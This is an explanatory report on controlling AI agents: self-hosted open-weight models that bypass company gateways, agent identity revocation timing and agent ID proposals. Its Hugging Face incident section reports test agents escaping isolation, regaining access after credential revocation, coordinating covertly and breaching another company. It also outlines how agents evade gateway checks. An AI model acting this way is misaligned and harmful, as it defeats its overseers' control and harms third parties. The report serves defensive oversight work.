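A company's own model server is the easiest to bring back under control because the company owns the accelerators and the network, so its administrators can decide which callers the server accepts. Such a server may bypass the gateway only because nobody connected the two. A research team might set one up for an experiment and share the address with a colleague, and within a few months a dozen agents could depend on it.

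A cloud company owns the accelerators it rents out and charges for them by the hour. If an employee rents one through the employer's cloud account, the cost appears on the employer's bill and an administrator can shut the accelerator down. If the employee pays with a personal card, the employer can at most detect an encrypted connection to a cloud service that the employer may use for many other purposes. The cloud company could close the employee's account, but it has little reason to suspect that an agent depends on that account.

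Running a model on a personal machine requires no account with anyone. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed model servers by researchers at the security company SentinelOne. This keeps strangers out, but it also hides the model from gateways and network scans.

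A third-party host runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access to them. An agent that uses such a host still sends each model call over a network, and the host can refuse it. The agent's employer can add the host to its gateway as another provider and block direct connections. Where no employer does this, the host's own rules apply. A host that demanded proof of each agent's identity could lose customers to one that didn't, since both can offer the same model. By contrast, a developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide which companies offer the model and on what terms.

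Some people host models for strangers by accident, because changing one Ollama setting opens a server to the whole internet. SentinelLABS found a large number of servers that anyone could use without authentication. An unregistered agent could get its answers from one of these at the owner's expense. Blocking all outgoing network traffic by default would stop this, but a block list of known model services probably wouldn't, because many of the addresses belong to homes and small rented servers.

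### The hardware a self-hosted agent needs

Memory is the main obstacle to running a strong model. The parameters normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model, and the amount is easy to estimate:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. The table applies the formula to Amazon Ergo and three smaller model sizes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Ergo as the leading US open-weight model in December 2026.

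| Parameters | At 16 bits (2 bytes) | At 8 bits (1 byte) | At 4 bits (half a byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion (Amazon Ergo) | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 40 GB | 20 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |

Ergo would need 28 data-centre accelerators with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its parameters at 16 bits. At 4 bits, they would fit on seven, and a server with eight would have 90 GB left over. The server needs this memory for the text it is processing, and agents' long requests use a lot of it.

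Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which cuts the computation to about a twentieth of what using them all would take. All the parameters must still be held in memory, because the model may use different ones for the next token.

For a small user, paying a host by the token is usually much cheaper than renting a server. If each accelerator cost $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), a server with eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month if it ran continuously. AISI estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At the GLM-5.2 price, the server's monthly rent would buy about 38 billion tokens.

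People would therefore rarely rent a whole server for one invoice agent just to save money. They might do it to keep invoices private, to stop a provider from changing the model, or to avoid the register. Someone who only wants a cheap open-weight model will probably use a third-party host, which a company gateway can still cover.

Smaller models need much less equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A copy of that analysis on Longterm Wiki uses Nvidia's RTX 5090 as its example, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500 and could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 GB of the card's 32 GB of memory. The models that the card could run matched the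 strongest models available 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautions that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

Many people run even smaller models. Of the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found, 26% had models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, the most common size range. Of the compression formats it recorded, 72% used 4 bits. At 4 bits, the formula gives 4 to 7 GB for the parameters of these models, so an employee could run one on an ordinary laptop for an agent that reads invoices, though it would be slower and make more mistakes than the best hosted models.

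### How far downloadable models lag behind

The hardware matters only if a downloaded model is good enough for the agent's work. Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since closed models first matched today's best open-weight model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by four months on average. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

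The estimated lag depends heavily on the phrase "not significantly better". To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model needed to beat the closed model in only 5% of these resamples to count as having caught up. If Epoch had required a higher best-estimate score, the lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 index points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

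Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Leading laboratories also hold back some of their most capable models, so the index leaves them out.

AISI tested cyber skills and found a lag of four to seven months. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

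The longer lag on the simulated networks may be more relevant to agents, which have to keep working through many steps. But AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it used few networks and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or persistence. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them, and it warns against applying the results to other skills.

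AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and further behind Mythos Preview at 165. They put the lag at six to seven months and caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

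General measures from December vary widely. Raschka compares models on a single index designed to track progress over time. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models available to the public, and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, citing tighter US limits on renting computing power and stronger defences against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

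Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how an agent will perform. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, notes that standard tests give each model a simple loop and a command line, although developers train models inside fuller agent programs such as Claude Code. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, describing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Both could be right, since a model can handle a lot of routine work and still fail at a research organisation's tasks.

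### How many self-hosted models are running

The best public count covers only servers exposed to the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January, with a little over 30% of the servers in China.

Far fewer servers ran at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while the 13% it saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of its observations. It estimates the persistent core at about 23,000 servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 in a single day. More than 20,000 is therefore a better estimate of how many were reachable on a typical day, although both figures come partly from the same scanning company.

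More than 48% of the servers that SentinelLABS found advertised tool calling. The models on those servers can return requests to use tools, but there may be no program carrying the requests out. If the same share applied to the one-day count and each of those servers supported one agent, they would account for about 10,000 agents. The real figure could be far from this, because one server could support 60 agents or none.

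The scan also has a strong bias toward carelessly configured servers. It detects Ollama servers whose owners changed the default setting, but misses those that accept only local requests or sit behind a company firewall, as well as models that run on other software. The total number of self-hosted models could therefore be many times larger than the count.

The scan also doesn't reliably separate rented accelerators from personal machines. When SentinelLABS sorted the servers by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. When it grouped them into broader tiers, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. It couldn't classify 16% or 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

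A cloud-security company could fill some of the gaps by counting how many customer accounts contain software for running models. This would include private servers that an internet scan misses, but an account with one forgotten test would count the same as an account with hundreds of agents. The count would also omit personal machines and companies that don't buy the security product.

A routing service, which passes each request to the model the customer chooses, can report what share of its tokens goes to open-weight models. Those models generally run on hosting companies' servers, so a high share would show that customers like open-weight models but not that they host them themselves. More self-hosting could lower the share, because customers who moved to their own hardware would drop out of the figures. Developers who use a routing service to compare models may also choose differently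 from companies that have a contract with one provider.

### Bringing self-hosted models back under a gate

A company can put its own model server behind the gateway it uses for hosted models. The gateway then holds the server's credential, and agents present their own identities as they would for any other provider. The server must accept requests only from the gateway. Administrators should also keep agents off the machine that runs the server, since a program there may be able to call the model locally.

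The company first has to know that the server exists. Ollama normally listens on port 11434 (a numbered entry point for network connections), so an administrator can scan the company network for machines that answer there. SentinelLABS found that these servers also list their capabilities on request. Such a scan would probably find the research team's server, but not a laptop that still has the default setting.

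To find models on laptops, the company needs software on each machine that looks for known programs for running models, very large files or sustained use of the graphics chip. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 7 GB, which is easy to notice. But these searches will mostly find people who weren't trying to hide anything. Someone hiding a model can rename the file, and video editing or games also keep a graphics chip busy. A program that loads a small model into itself may not open a network port.

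If no search finds a self-hosted model, the company still has the tool gate, which works wherever the model runs but covers only protected systems. The tools must require an agent's own identity, because an agent using an employee's login would pass as that employee.

The company can do little about an accelerator that an employee rents with a personal card, but the rental business could require registration. Governments already regulate who may rent computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on how data centres lend capacity to Chinese organisations, and the region now has spare capacity, which suggests that rental rules can affect large customers. But a single agent needs far less capacity. The 4-bit version of Ergo fits on a server with eight accelerators, and many smaller models need only one, so a rule that covered such an agent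 would also have to cover a huge number of small, ordinary rentals.

Registration would identify the customer rather than the agent. It would still help in an emergency because, as SentinelLABS notes, a cloud provider can disable a machine or revoke its credentials, though there may be nobody who can do this on home networks and small rented servers.

| Measure | Company's model server | Rented accelerator | Personal machine | Third-party host |
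|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the company's gateway | Yes | If the company controls the rental | No | Yes, as another provider |
| Searching managed machines and networks | Yes | If the rental is on a company account | Only if the company manages it | Only calls from company machines or networks |
| Refusing unregistered callers at tools | Protected tools only | Protected tools only | Protected tools only | Protected tools only |
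| Registration at accelerator providers | No | Yes, if the provider takes part | No | The host if it rents its hardware, but not its customers |

An agent on an employee's own computer at home is the hardest case. Only the check at the tools can catch it, and an agent used for private purposes may never call the employer's tools. In the example of the company with 1,000 agents, the 40 on laptops would be easier to find than an agent on a home computer if the company managed those laptops.

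### Is the gap small, or is it growing?

Self-hosting probably affects few of the agents that matter most. Closed models have stayed ahead on general measures and in cyber skills, and their developers normally offer them only through endpoints they control. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3 together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. A team that needs the best available model has to use a hosted one, and a gateway can refuse that team's calls.

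But many agents don't need the best available model. Matching an invoice to an order requires the same ability however much hosted models improve. Suppose a hosted model first becomes able to do some task in January. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will become able to do it sometime between May and August. If models that run on a single gaming card stay 6 to 12 months behind, an employee could start running one that does the task at home sometime between July and the following January.

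More tasks will move out of the gateway's reach even if the lag between downloadable and frontier models stays the same, because downloadable models will still improve as the frontier does. Whether a larger share of agents escapes depends on whether people give agents harder work as quickly as the models improve. If they do, most agents will continue to need hosted models. But if most agents keep doing office work that a two-year-old model could handle, nearly all of them could run on self-hosted models.

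Teams that can self-host won't necessarily do so. Third-party hosts are cheap, and a team that can register an agent in an afternoon has little reason to maintain its own server, but a three-week approval process would give it one. The organisation therefore has some influence over how many honest teams leave the gateway, because it controls how difficult registration is.

A gateway has much less influence over people who want to avoid identification, and they may not need the strongest model. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch's measure, that model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. An attacker could do the same work on a rented server without making any calls that a model provider's gateway could refuse.

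Once a developer releases a model's parameters, no single organisation can make decisions for everyone who uses it. SentinelLABS found servers scattered across thousands of networks, but three model families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) were consistently the most common. A few developers therefore determine much of what self-hosted agents can do, although they can't switch any of those agents off. Fewer or later releases would slow the growth in what people can download, but wouldn't affect the copies they already have, which may be good enough for years for an agent that reads invoices.

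## How quickly does revoking an identity stop an agent, and what keeps running?

When an agent depends on a gateway for its model calls, revoking its identity may stop those calls within minutes or only after several hours, depending mostly on how the gateway checks the agent's token. Anything the agent has already started, such as a script or a scheduled job, can keep running after the calls stop.

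### The worst-case stopping time

Many tokens carry an expiry time and the signature of the server that issued them. A gateway can check both by itself, without asking the issuer whether the agent is still allowed to call. This is fast and keeps working when the issuer is down. But a token issued one second before the revocation remains valid for its whole life, and the agent can start a model call just before it expires. If the gateway lets that answer finish, the longest possible delay is

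stopping time = token life + longest response in progress

For example, with a 60-minute token and a 2-minute response, a revocation could take up to 62 minutes to stop the agent. Most would take less. If the invoice agent renews its token after 80% of its life, as Redpanda suggests, its newest token is never more than 48 minutes old. A revocation at a random time would leave between 12 and 60 minutes on that token, or 36 on average.

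A gateway can instead look up the agent's identity on every call. The revocation first has to reach every copy of the gateway. Each copy may also reuse the result of an earlier lookup for a short time, and it could have stored an "allowed" result just before the revocation arrived. The longest delay is then

stopping time = time for the revocation to spread + cache life + longest response in progress

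If the revocation takes 5 seconds to spread, the cache lasts 60 seconds and the response takes 120, the total is 185 seconds, about a twentieth of the delay in the first example. The response accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 185 seconds, so a shorter cache lifetime would help less than cutting off the response. A gateway that closed the agent's open connections on revocation would reduce the worst case to 65 seconds.

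Both formulas assume that the agent can't get a new token after the revocation. But if an administrator revokes one of the invoice agent's client secrets and the agent holds a second one, it can use that secret to get another token.

Shorter tokens would reduce the delay without a lookup on every call. With a 5-minute token, the delay in the first example falls from 62 minutes to 7. But if the server that issues tokens went down for longer than five minutes, every agent would stop. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter tokens for its own services and found that they made those services less reliable without removing the risk.

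### What gateway makers document

Anthropic's gateway for Claude Code issues tokens that last an hour by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway configuration*. The developer's program renews them in the background if the company's sign-in system supports that. If it doesn't, Anthropic suggests using tokens that last 8 or 12 hours so that developers don't have to sign in through a browser every hour. With those longer tokens, a revocation could take up to 12 hours to take full effect.

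To cut off access quickly, an administrator could replace the secret that the gateway uses to sign tokens. Anthropic's normal procedure is to add a new secret, wait for one token lifetime and then remove the old one. Removing the old secret at once and restarting the gateway should make every existing token fail, but this would interrupt all developers, not just the one whose access is being revoked.

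Redpanda describes its access tokens as short-lived but doesn't say how long they last. Revoking the invoice agent's client secret makes its next request for a token fail. A forbid rule in the agent's access policy would probably stop the agent sooner, because the gateway applies that policy to every call, including calls with a token that hasn't expired.

### Revocation in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft says administrators can disable agents in Entra at three levels. Disabling one agent identity blocks its access and stops Entra from issuing it tokens. Disabling a blueprint, the template behind a group of agents, does the same to every agent created from it and prevents anyone from creating more. Conditional Access, a set of rules that Entra applies when a person or program requests a token, can block every agent in the organisation.

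Whether to disable one agent's identity or the whole blueprint depends on what went wrong. If the North America sales agent has faulty instructions, disabling its identity is enough. But someone who stole the blueprint's credential could still obtain tokens for the four other sales agents, so an administrator who suspects theft would have to disable the blueprint and replace its credentials.

Microsoft says that an agent's owner or sponsor can also disable it, using a page for ordinary employees. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests in which sponsors could not do this, so a company that expects sponsors to disable agents in an emergency should check beforehand that they can.

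A single Conditional Access policy doesn't cover every agent. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three:

- The first blocks agents that sign in as themselves.
- The second blocks agents that have a user account, with a mailbox and chat access like an employee's.
- The third blocks employees from signing in to agents, and so prevents agents from acting for them.

The third policy is necessary because when an agent acts on an employee's behalf, Entra issues the token to the employee, so a rule about agent identities doesn't match it. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* adds that none of these rules affects an agent that uses an API key, because it never requests a token from Entra.

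Microsoft recommends running Conditional Access policies in report-only mode first, which logs what they would block but blocks nothing. A company that wants an emergency switch therefore has to prepare and test it in advance. Marking an agent as compromised in Entra raises its risk level to high, but Conditional Access blocks the agent only if someone has already written a policy against high-risk agents.

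#### Tokens already issued

Conditional Access decides whether to issue an agent's next token, so a blocked agent can keep acting until its current token expires. Microsoft says tokens last one hour by default, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) says 60 or 90 minutes. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, says that blocking a risky agent's tokens halts its ability to act "immediately", but this is true only if the current token has just expired.

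Microsoft can shorten the wait for a token to expire with continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra notifies a service directly of security-relevant changes, so the service can refuse the token early. Microsoft aims for nearly instant notification but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

Continuous access evaluation covers much less for programs than it does for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft 365, and only if the program's developer has opted in. The page doesn't mention agent identities. Compass Security notes that Microsoft built these on the same kind of account that other programs use. The feature may therefore cover them too, but an administrator shouldn't rely on that without testing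 it.

A company's own model gateway isn't part of Microsoft Graph, so it wouldn't receive these notifications. If it accepts Entra tokens and checks only their signature and expiry, an agent disabled in Entra could keep calling models for another hour. The company could avoid this by also blocking the agent at the gateway.

Early revocation also has a drawback when a notification has no effect, because the token can keep working until it expires. Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, since services no longer depend on expiry to cut people off. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which the author deleted the account of an application he was using. He could still send requests to Microsoft Graph for up to 24 hours after Entra had issued the token, although Microsoft's documentation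 said otherwise. This was one informal test of a person's session in an application, so it doesn't show how an agent's token would behave.

The table applies the formulas to the documented values, again with an illustrative 2-minute response.

| Product and setting | Longest documented wait | Worst case with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps gateway, default token | 1 hour | 1 hour 2 minutes |
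| Claude apps gateway, no background renewal | 8 or 12 hours | 8 hours 2 minutes or 12 hours 2 minutes |
| Entra, default token | 1 hour | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Entra with early revocation, notification works | 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Entra with early revocation, notification fails | 28 hours | 28 hours 2 minutes |

Changes to Conditional Access policies can take effect more slowly than changes to an account. Microsoft says a policy change may take up to a day to reach services that enforce the policies directly, such as Exchange Online, though it has reduced this to two hours in some cases. Disabling an agent's identity is therefore better than changing a policy when the agent must be stopped urgently.

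### What a refused model call leaves running

Suppose the gateway refuses the invoice agent's next model call at 10:00. The agent can make no more decisions, but its earlier decisions can still have effects:

- **Commands already started.** A script that pays 400 invoices in turn doesn't need a model, so it continues to the end of the list.
- **Scheduled jobs.** If the agent set that script to run every night, the operating system will start it at midnight as usual.
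- **Deployed code.** A small web service that the agent wrote to approve refunds will go on approving them.
- **Other credentials.** A key to the payment system works until somebody revokes it there, and the script may hold a copy.
- **Subagents with another identity.** The gateway refuses subagents that share the revoked credential, but a subagent with its own registered identity passes the check.

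A gate at the payment system could also stop the script, if the script uses the agent's identity and the revocation reaches the payment system.

Shutting down the agent's machine would end the running script and prevent the nightly job from starting there. It would not affect the refund service if the agent had deployed it elsewhere. To find what the agent left behind, an investigator could start with the gateway's log of tool calls, but would also have to look for accounts, keys and programs created while the agent was running.

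### Stopping too much

Revocation can also stop agents that are working properly, such as copies of the invoice agent that share an identity with a faulty one. Disabling the sales blueprint because of one faulty assistant would leave five sales teams without their assistants.

Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities can make existing agents fail and product features quietly stop working, so the first sign may be a rise in helpdesk calls. Some of Microsoft's own security tools use agent identities, including one that helps manage Conditional Access. An administrator who blocked every agent during an attack could therefore lose tools that were helping to defend the company. Microsoft also warns that teams may respond to a block by running their agents under ordinary application accounts, where administrators can't easily tell them from other software.

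A sudden stop may also leave a task half done. Suppose the invoice agent has paid a supplier but hasn't yet marked the order as paid. If its identity is later re-enabled, the agent may find the order apparently unpaid and pay it again. The payment system could prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same invoice number. Alternatively, the gateway could let the agent finish its current task but not start another. That would suit an agent with a minor fault, but it would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the agent.

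Administrators may take longer to decide to revoke an identity if doing so would also stop useful agents. An administrator who can stop one copy of an agent will probably act on weaker evidence than one who would have to stop 50 useful agents along with it.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, with a timeline that separates the warnings from the responses.

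| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test run. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
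| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised another alert. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the active test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked new runs of the test and found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one more version of the model running and shut it down. |

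The attack on Hugging Face ended before the alert of 19 July, so OpenAI's responders did not stop it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts and messages for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though they don't know why so many ended then. They didn't examine how OpenAI detected and contained the agents, so the times in the table come from OpenAI alone.

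People took much longer to decide to act than the tokens in most gateways last. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, so even a 62-minute revocation would have been short by comparison. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. The delay was far longer if counted from 27 June, when responders had already traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

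The credential revocation on 5 July had only a brief effect. OpenAI also rebuilt the internal service and stopped giving new runs the credential that many of its agents had shared. But early on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by a route that didn't depend on that credential.

Stopping the runs also left much to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running software containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. Agents in a run on 19 July had already used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Refusing the earlier agents' model calls would not have removed that material.

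#### What an identity check would have added

OpenAI was running both the agents and the models, so no outside provider could have refused these agents. OpenAI could have put a gateway in front of its own models, but a registration check would have let the agents through. OpenAI had started their test runs deliberately, so they would presumably have been registered.

Separate identities would have helped responders identify which agents to stop. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The counts are approximate, partly because the investigators relied on AI agents to read much of the material. Agents used names they had chosen themselves on the board, and OpenAI's report says they had shared a credential for the internal software service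 before the attack. If each agent had presented its own credential to that service, responders could have used the service's log to identify the agents misusing it.

A register might also have shortened the search for running copies of the model. OpenAI found the last copy ten days after the 19 July alert and says it had little traffic. If every run had been required to register the model it used, responders could have listed all the runs using that model family and revoked them together. OpenAI now plans tools that would let responders halt test runs by type of work, type of agent or task. These tools would need much the same information.

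Agent identities would have been less useful on 27 June, because responders knew which test was causing the trouble and the on-call staff judged that it could continue. More precise controls might have made a partial stop more attractive, but someone would still have had to recognise the danger. OpenAI also could not have cancelled the credentials for outside services that the agents found on the internet, because those belonged to other people. Cutting off the agents' model calls would have stopped them from making further decisions about how to use those credentials, but it would not have stopped them from leaving copies where others could find them.

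OpenAI has since set faster targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it now knows what to look for.

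If OpenAI meets these targets, people would take about an hour to decide on a pause, and token lifetime would matter much more than it did in July. A gateway that took another 62 minutes to stop the agents would roughly double the total time, while one that looked up each identity and stopped them in 185 seconds would add about 5%.

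## Could model providers require a registered identity from every customer?

The provider of a hosted model receives every call that its customers' agents make to that model, so it could do what a gateway does and refuse any call from an agent without a registered identity. Refusing calls would be easy, because providers already reject those that lack a valid key. Verifying identities would be harder, because a provider knows its customers only from the documents and payments they supply, and their agents only from the requests it receives.

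### What providers check today

OpenAI asks customers for more proof of identity as they seek more access. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says a developer must confirm a phone number to create a first API key, but not later ones. A new ChatGPT account no longer requires a phone number. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also asks some users for a copy of a government ID, but only "occasionally".

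Fuller checks apply to certain products, features and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes one check for businesses and one for individuals. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, a tax or registration number, and evidence that the person filling in the form can act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records. An individual has to show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Some models and features also require a separate review after verification, and approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

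A customer who fails OpenAI's verification keeps their existing access, so OpenAI requires verification only for additional access. If it required verification for every call, a customer who failed would lose all access.

If the company that runs the invoice agent passes all these checks, OpenAI has the company's legal name and tax number, but it can't tell whether a given call came from the invoice agent, the unregistered second agent or an employee's chat program. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *IDs for AI Systems* that an API token usually identifies a user or a device, and that an account only separates one user's activity from another's.

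A company gateway makes this worse for the provider, because it replaces each agent's credential with the company's own. In the example of the company with 1,000 agents, the provider might see the 700 that used the gateway as one customer with one key. To tell them apart, the provider would need the gateway to pass on an identifier for each agent. It would then have to trust the company to identify the agents correctly, because they run on machines the provider doesn't control.

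The provider could ask for stronger evidence, such as a SPIFFE certificate, but the customer would usually control the platform that issues it. A provider can more reliably identify agents that it hosts itself, since it starts each one and can issue the identity directly.

### Two proposals for agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Chan and his co-authors compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the maintenance and incident history of a particular Boeing 747, not just information about 747s in general.

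The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, the identifier takes the form

system_identifier:instance_identifier

where every instance of the same system shares the first half and only one instance has the second. An attribute can be any information that would help someone dealing with the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three:

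- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its test results;
- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

The last of these would help with subagents. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts subagents with several AI companies. Each subagent presents its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and his co-authors concede that the police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time and effort.

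The deployer that runs the system would issue the IDs. It can easily create a new ID when a user opens a new chat and keep the old one when the user reloads a saved chat. But it can't detect every instance, especially when one agent combines models from several companies. A user can also break the link between sessions by pasting text from an earlier session into a new one. The deployer could restore the link by searching for similar inputs, but this requires inspecting what customers write, and the proposal would reserve such inspection for high-stakes uses.

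A bank that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can establish the first two. The third is harder, and the proposal points to existing standards that tie a signed record to a particular piece of content. Even then, the bank has to trust the issuer.

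The company enters the invoice agent in the gateway's register once, but the agent might produce a new instance, with its own ID of this kind, for every batch of invoices. The ID would give an investigator more detail about one batch, but it might not show who is responsible for the agent, because the user's name is an optional attribute.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity binding from certification. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent. Certification means vouching for a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without supervision. The agent ID can carry both. Binding doesn't require publishing the person's name. Similarly, a registry links each car number plate to a person, but other drivers see only the plate.

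Certification is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study that found certified websites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This may be because dishonest operators had the most to gain from certification without checks.

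#### Who would have a reason to use them

The first company to put IDs on its agents gains little, because an ID is useful only when the other side recognises it. Both papers therefore discuss how the services that agents use could push companies to adopt IDs. A bank or telephone company could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs. A freelance work website could ask for an ID because its customers want to know that a person is responsible for the job. Governments could require banks to collect IDs for large transfers by AI systems.

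Websites adopted HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, in much this way. Browsers warned visitors about insecure sites and search engines ranked secure ones higher, but no central authority forced sites to switch. Similarly, the invoice agent's team might get an ID because the bank handled identified payments faster.

*IDs for AI Systems* recommends something much weaker than a gateway's rule. It supports only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people, and says that services should still admit instances without IDs. The 2025 paper raises a further difficulty for services that also deal with ordinary software. Ordinary programs have no agent IDs, so these services can't refuse every caller that lacks one. A model provider has the same problem, because many of its customers call a model from programs that aren't agents. It could demand an ID from all of them,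 but then its register would list programs of every kind.

### What official bodies ask for

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced its release on 1 May.

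The agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not listed. A central decision point should check identity and permission for each request.

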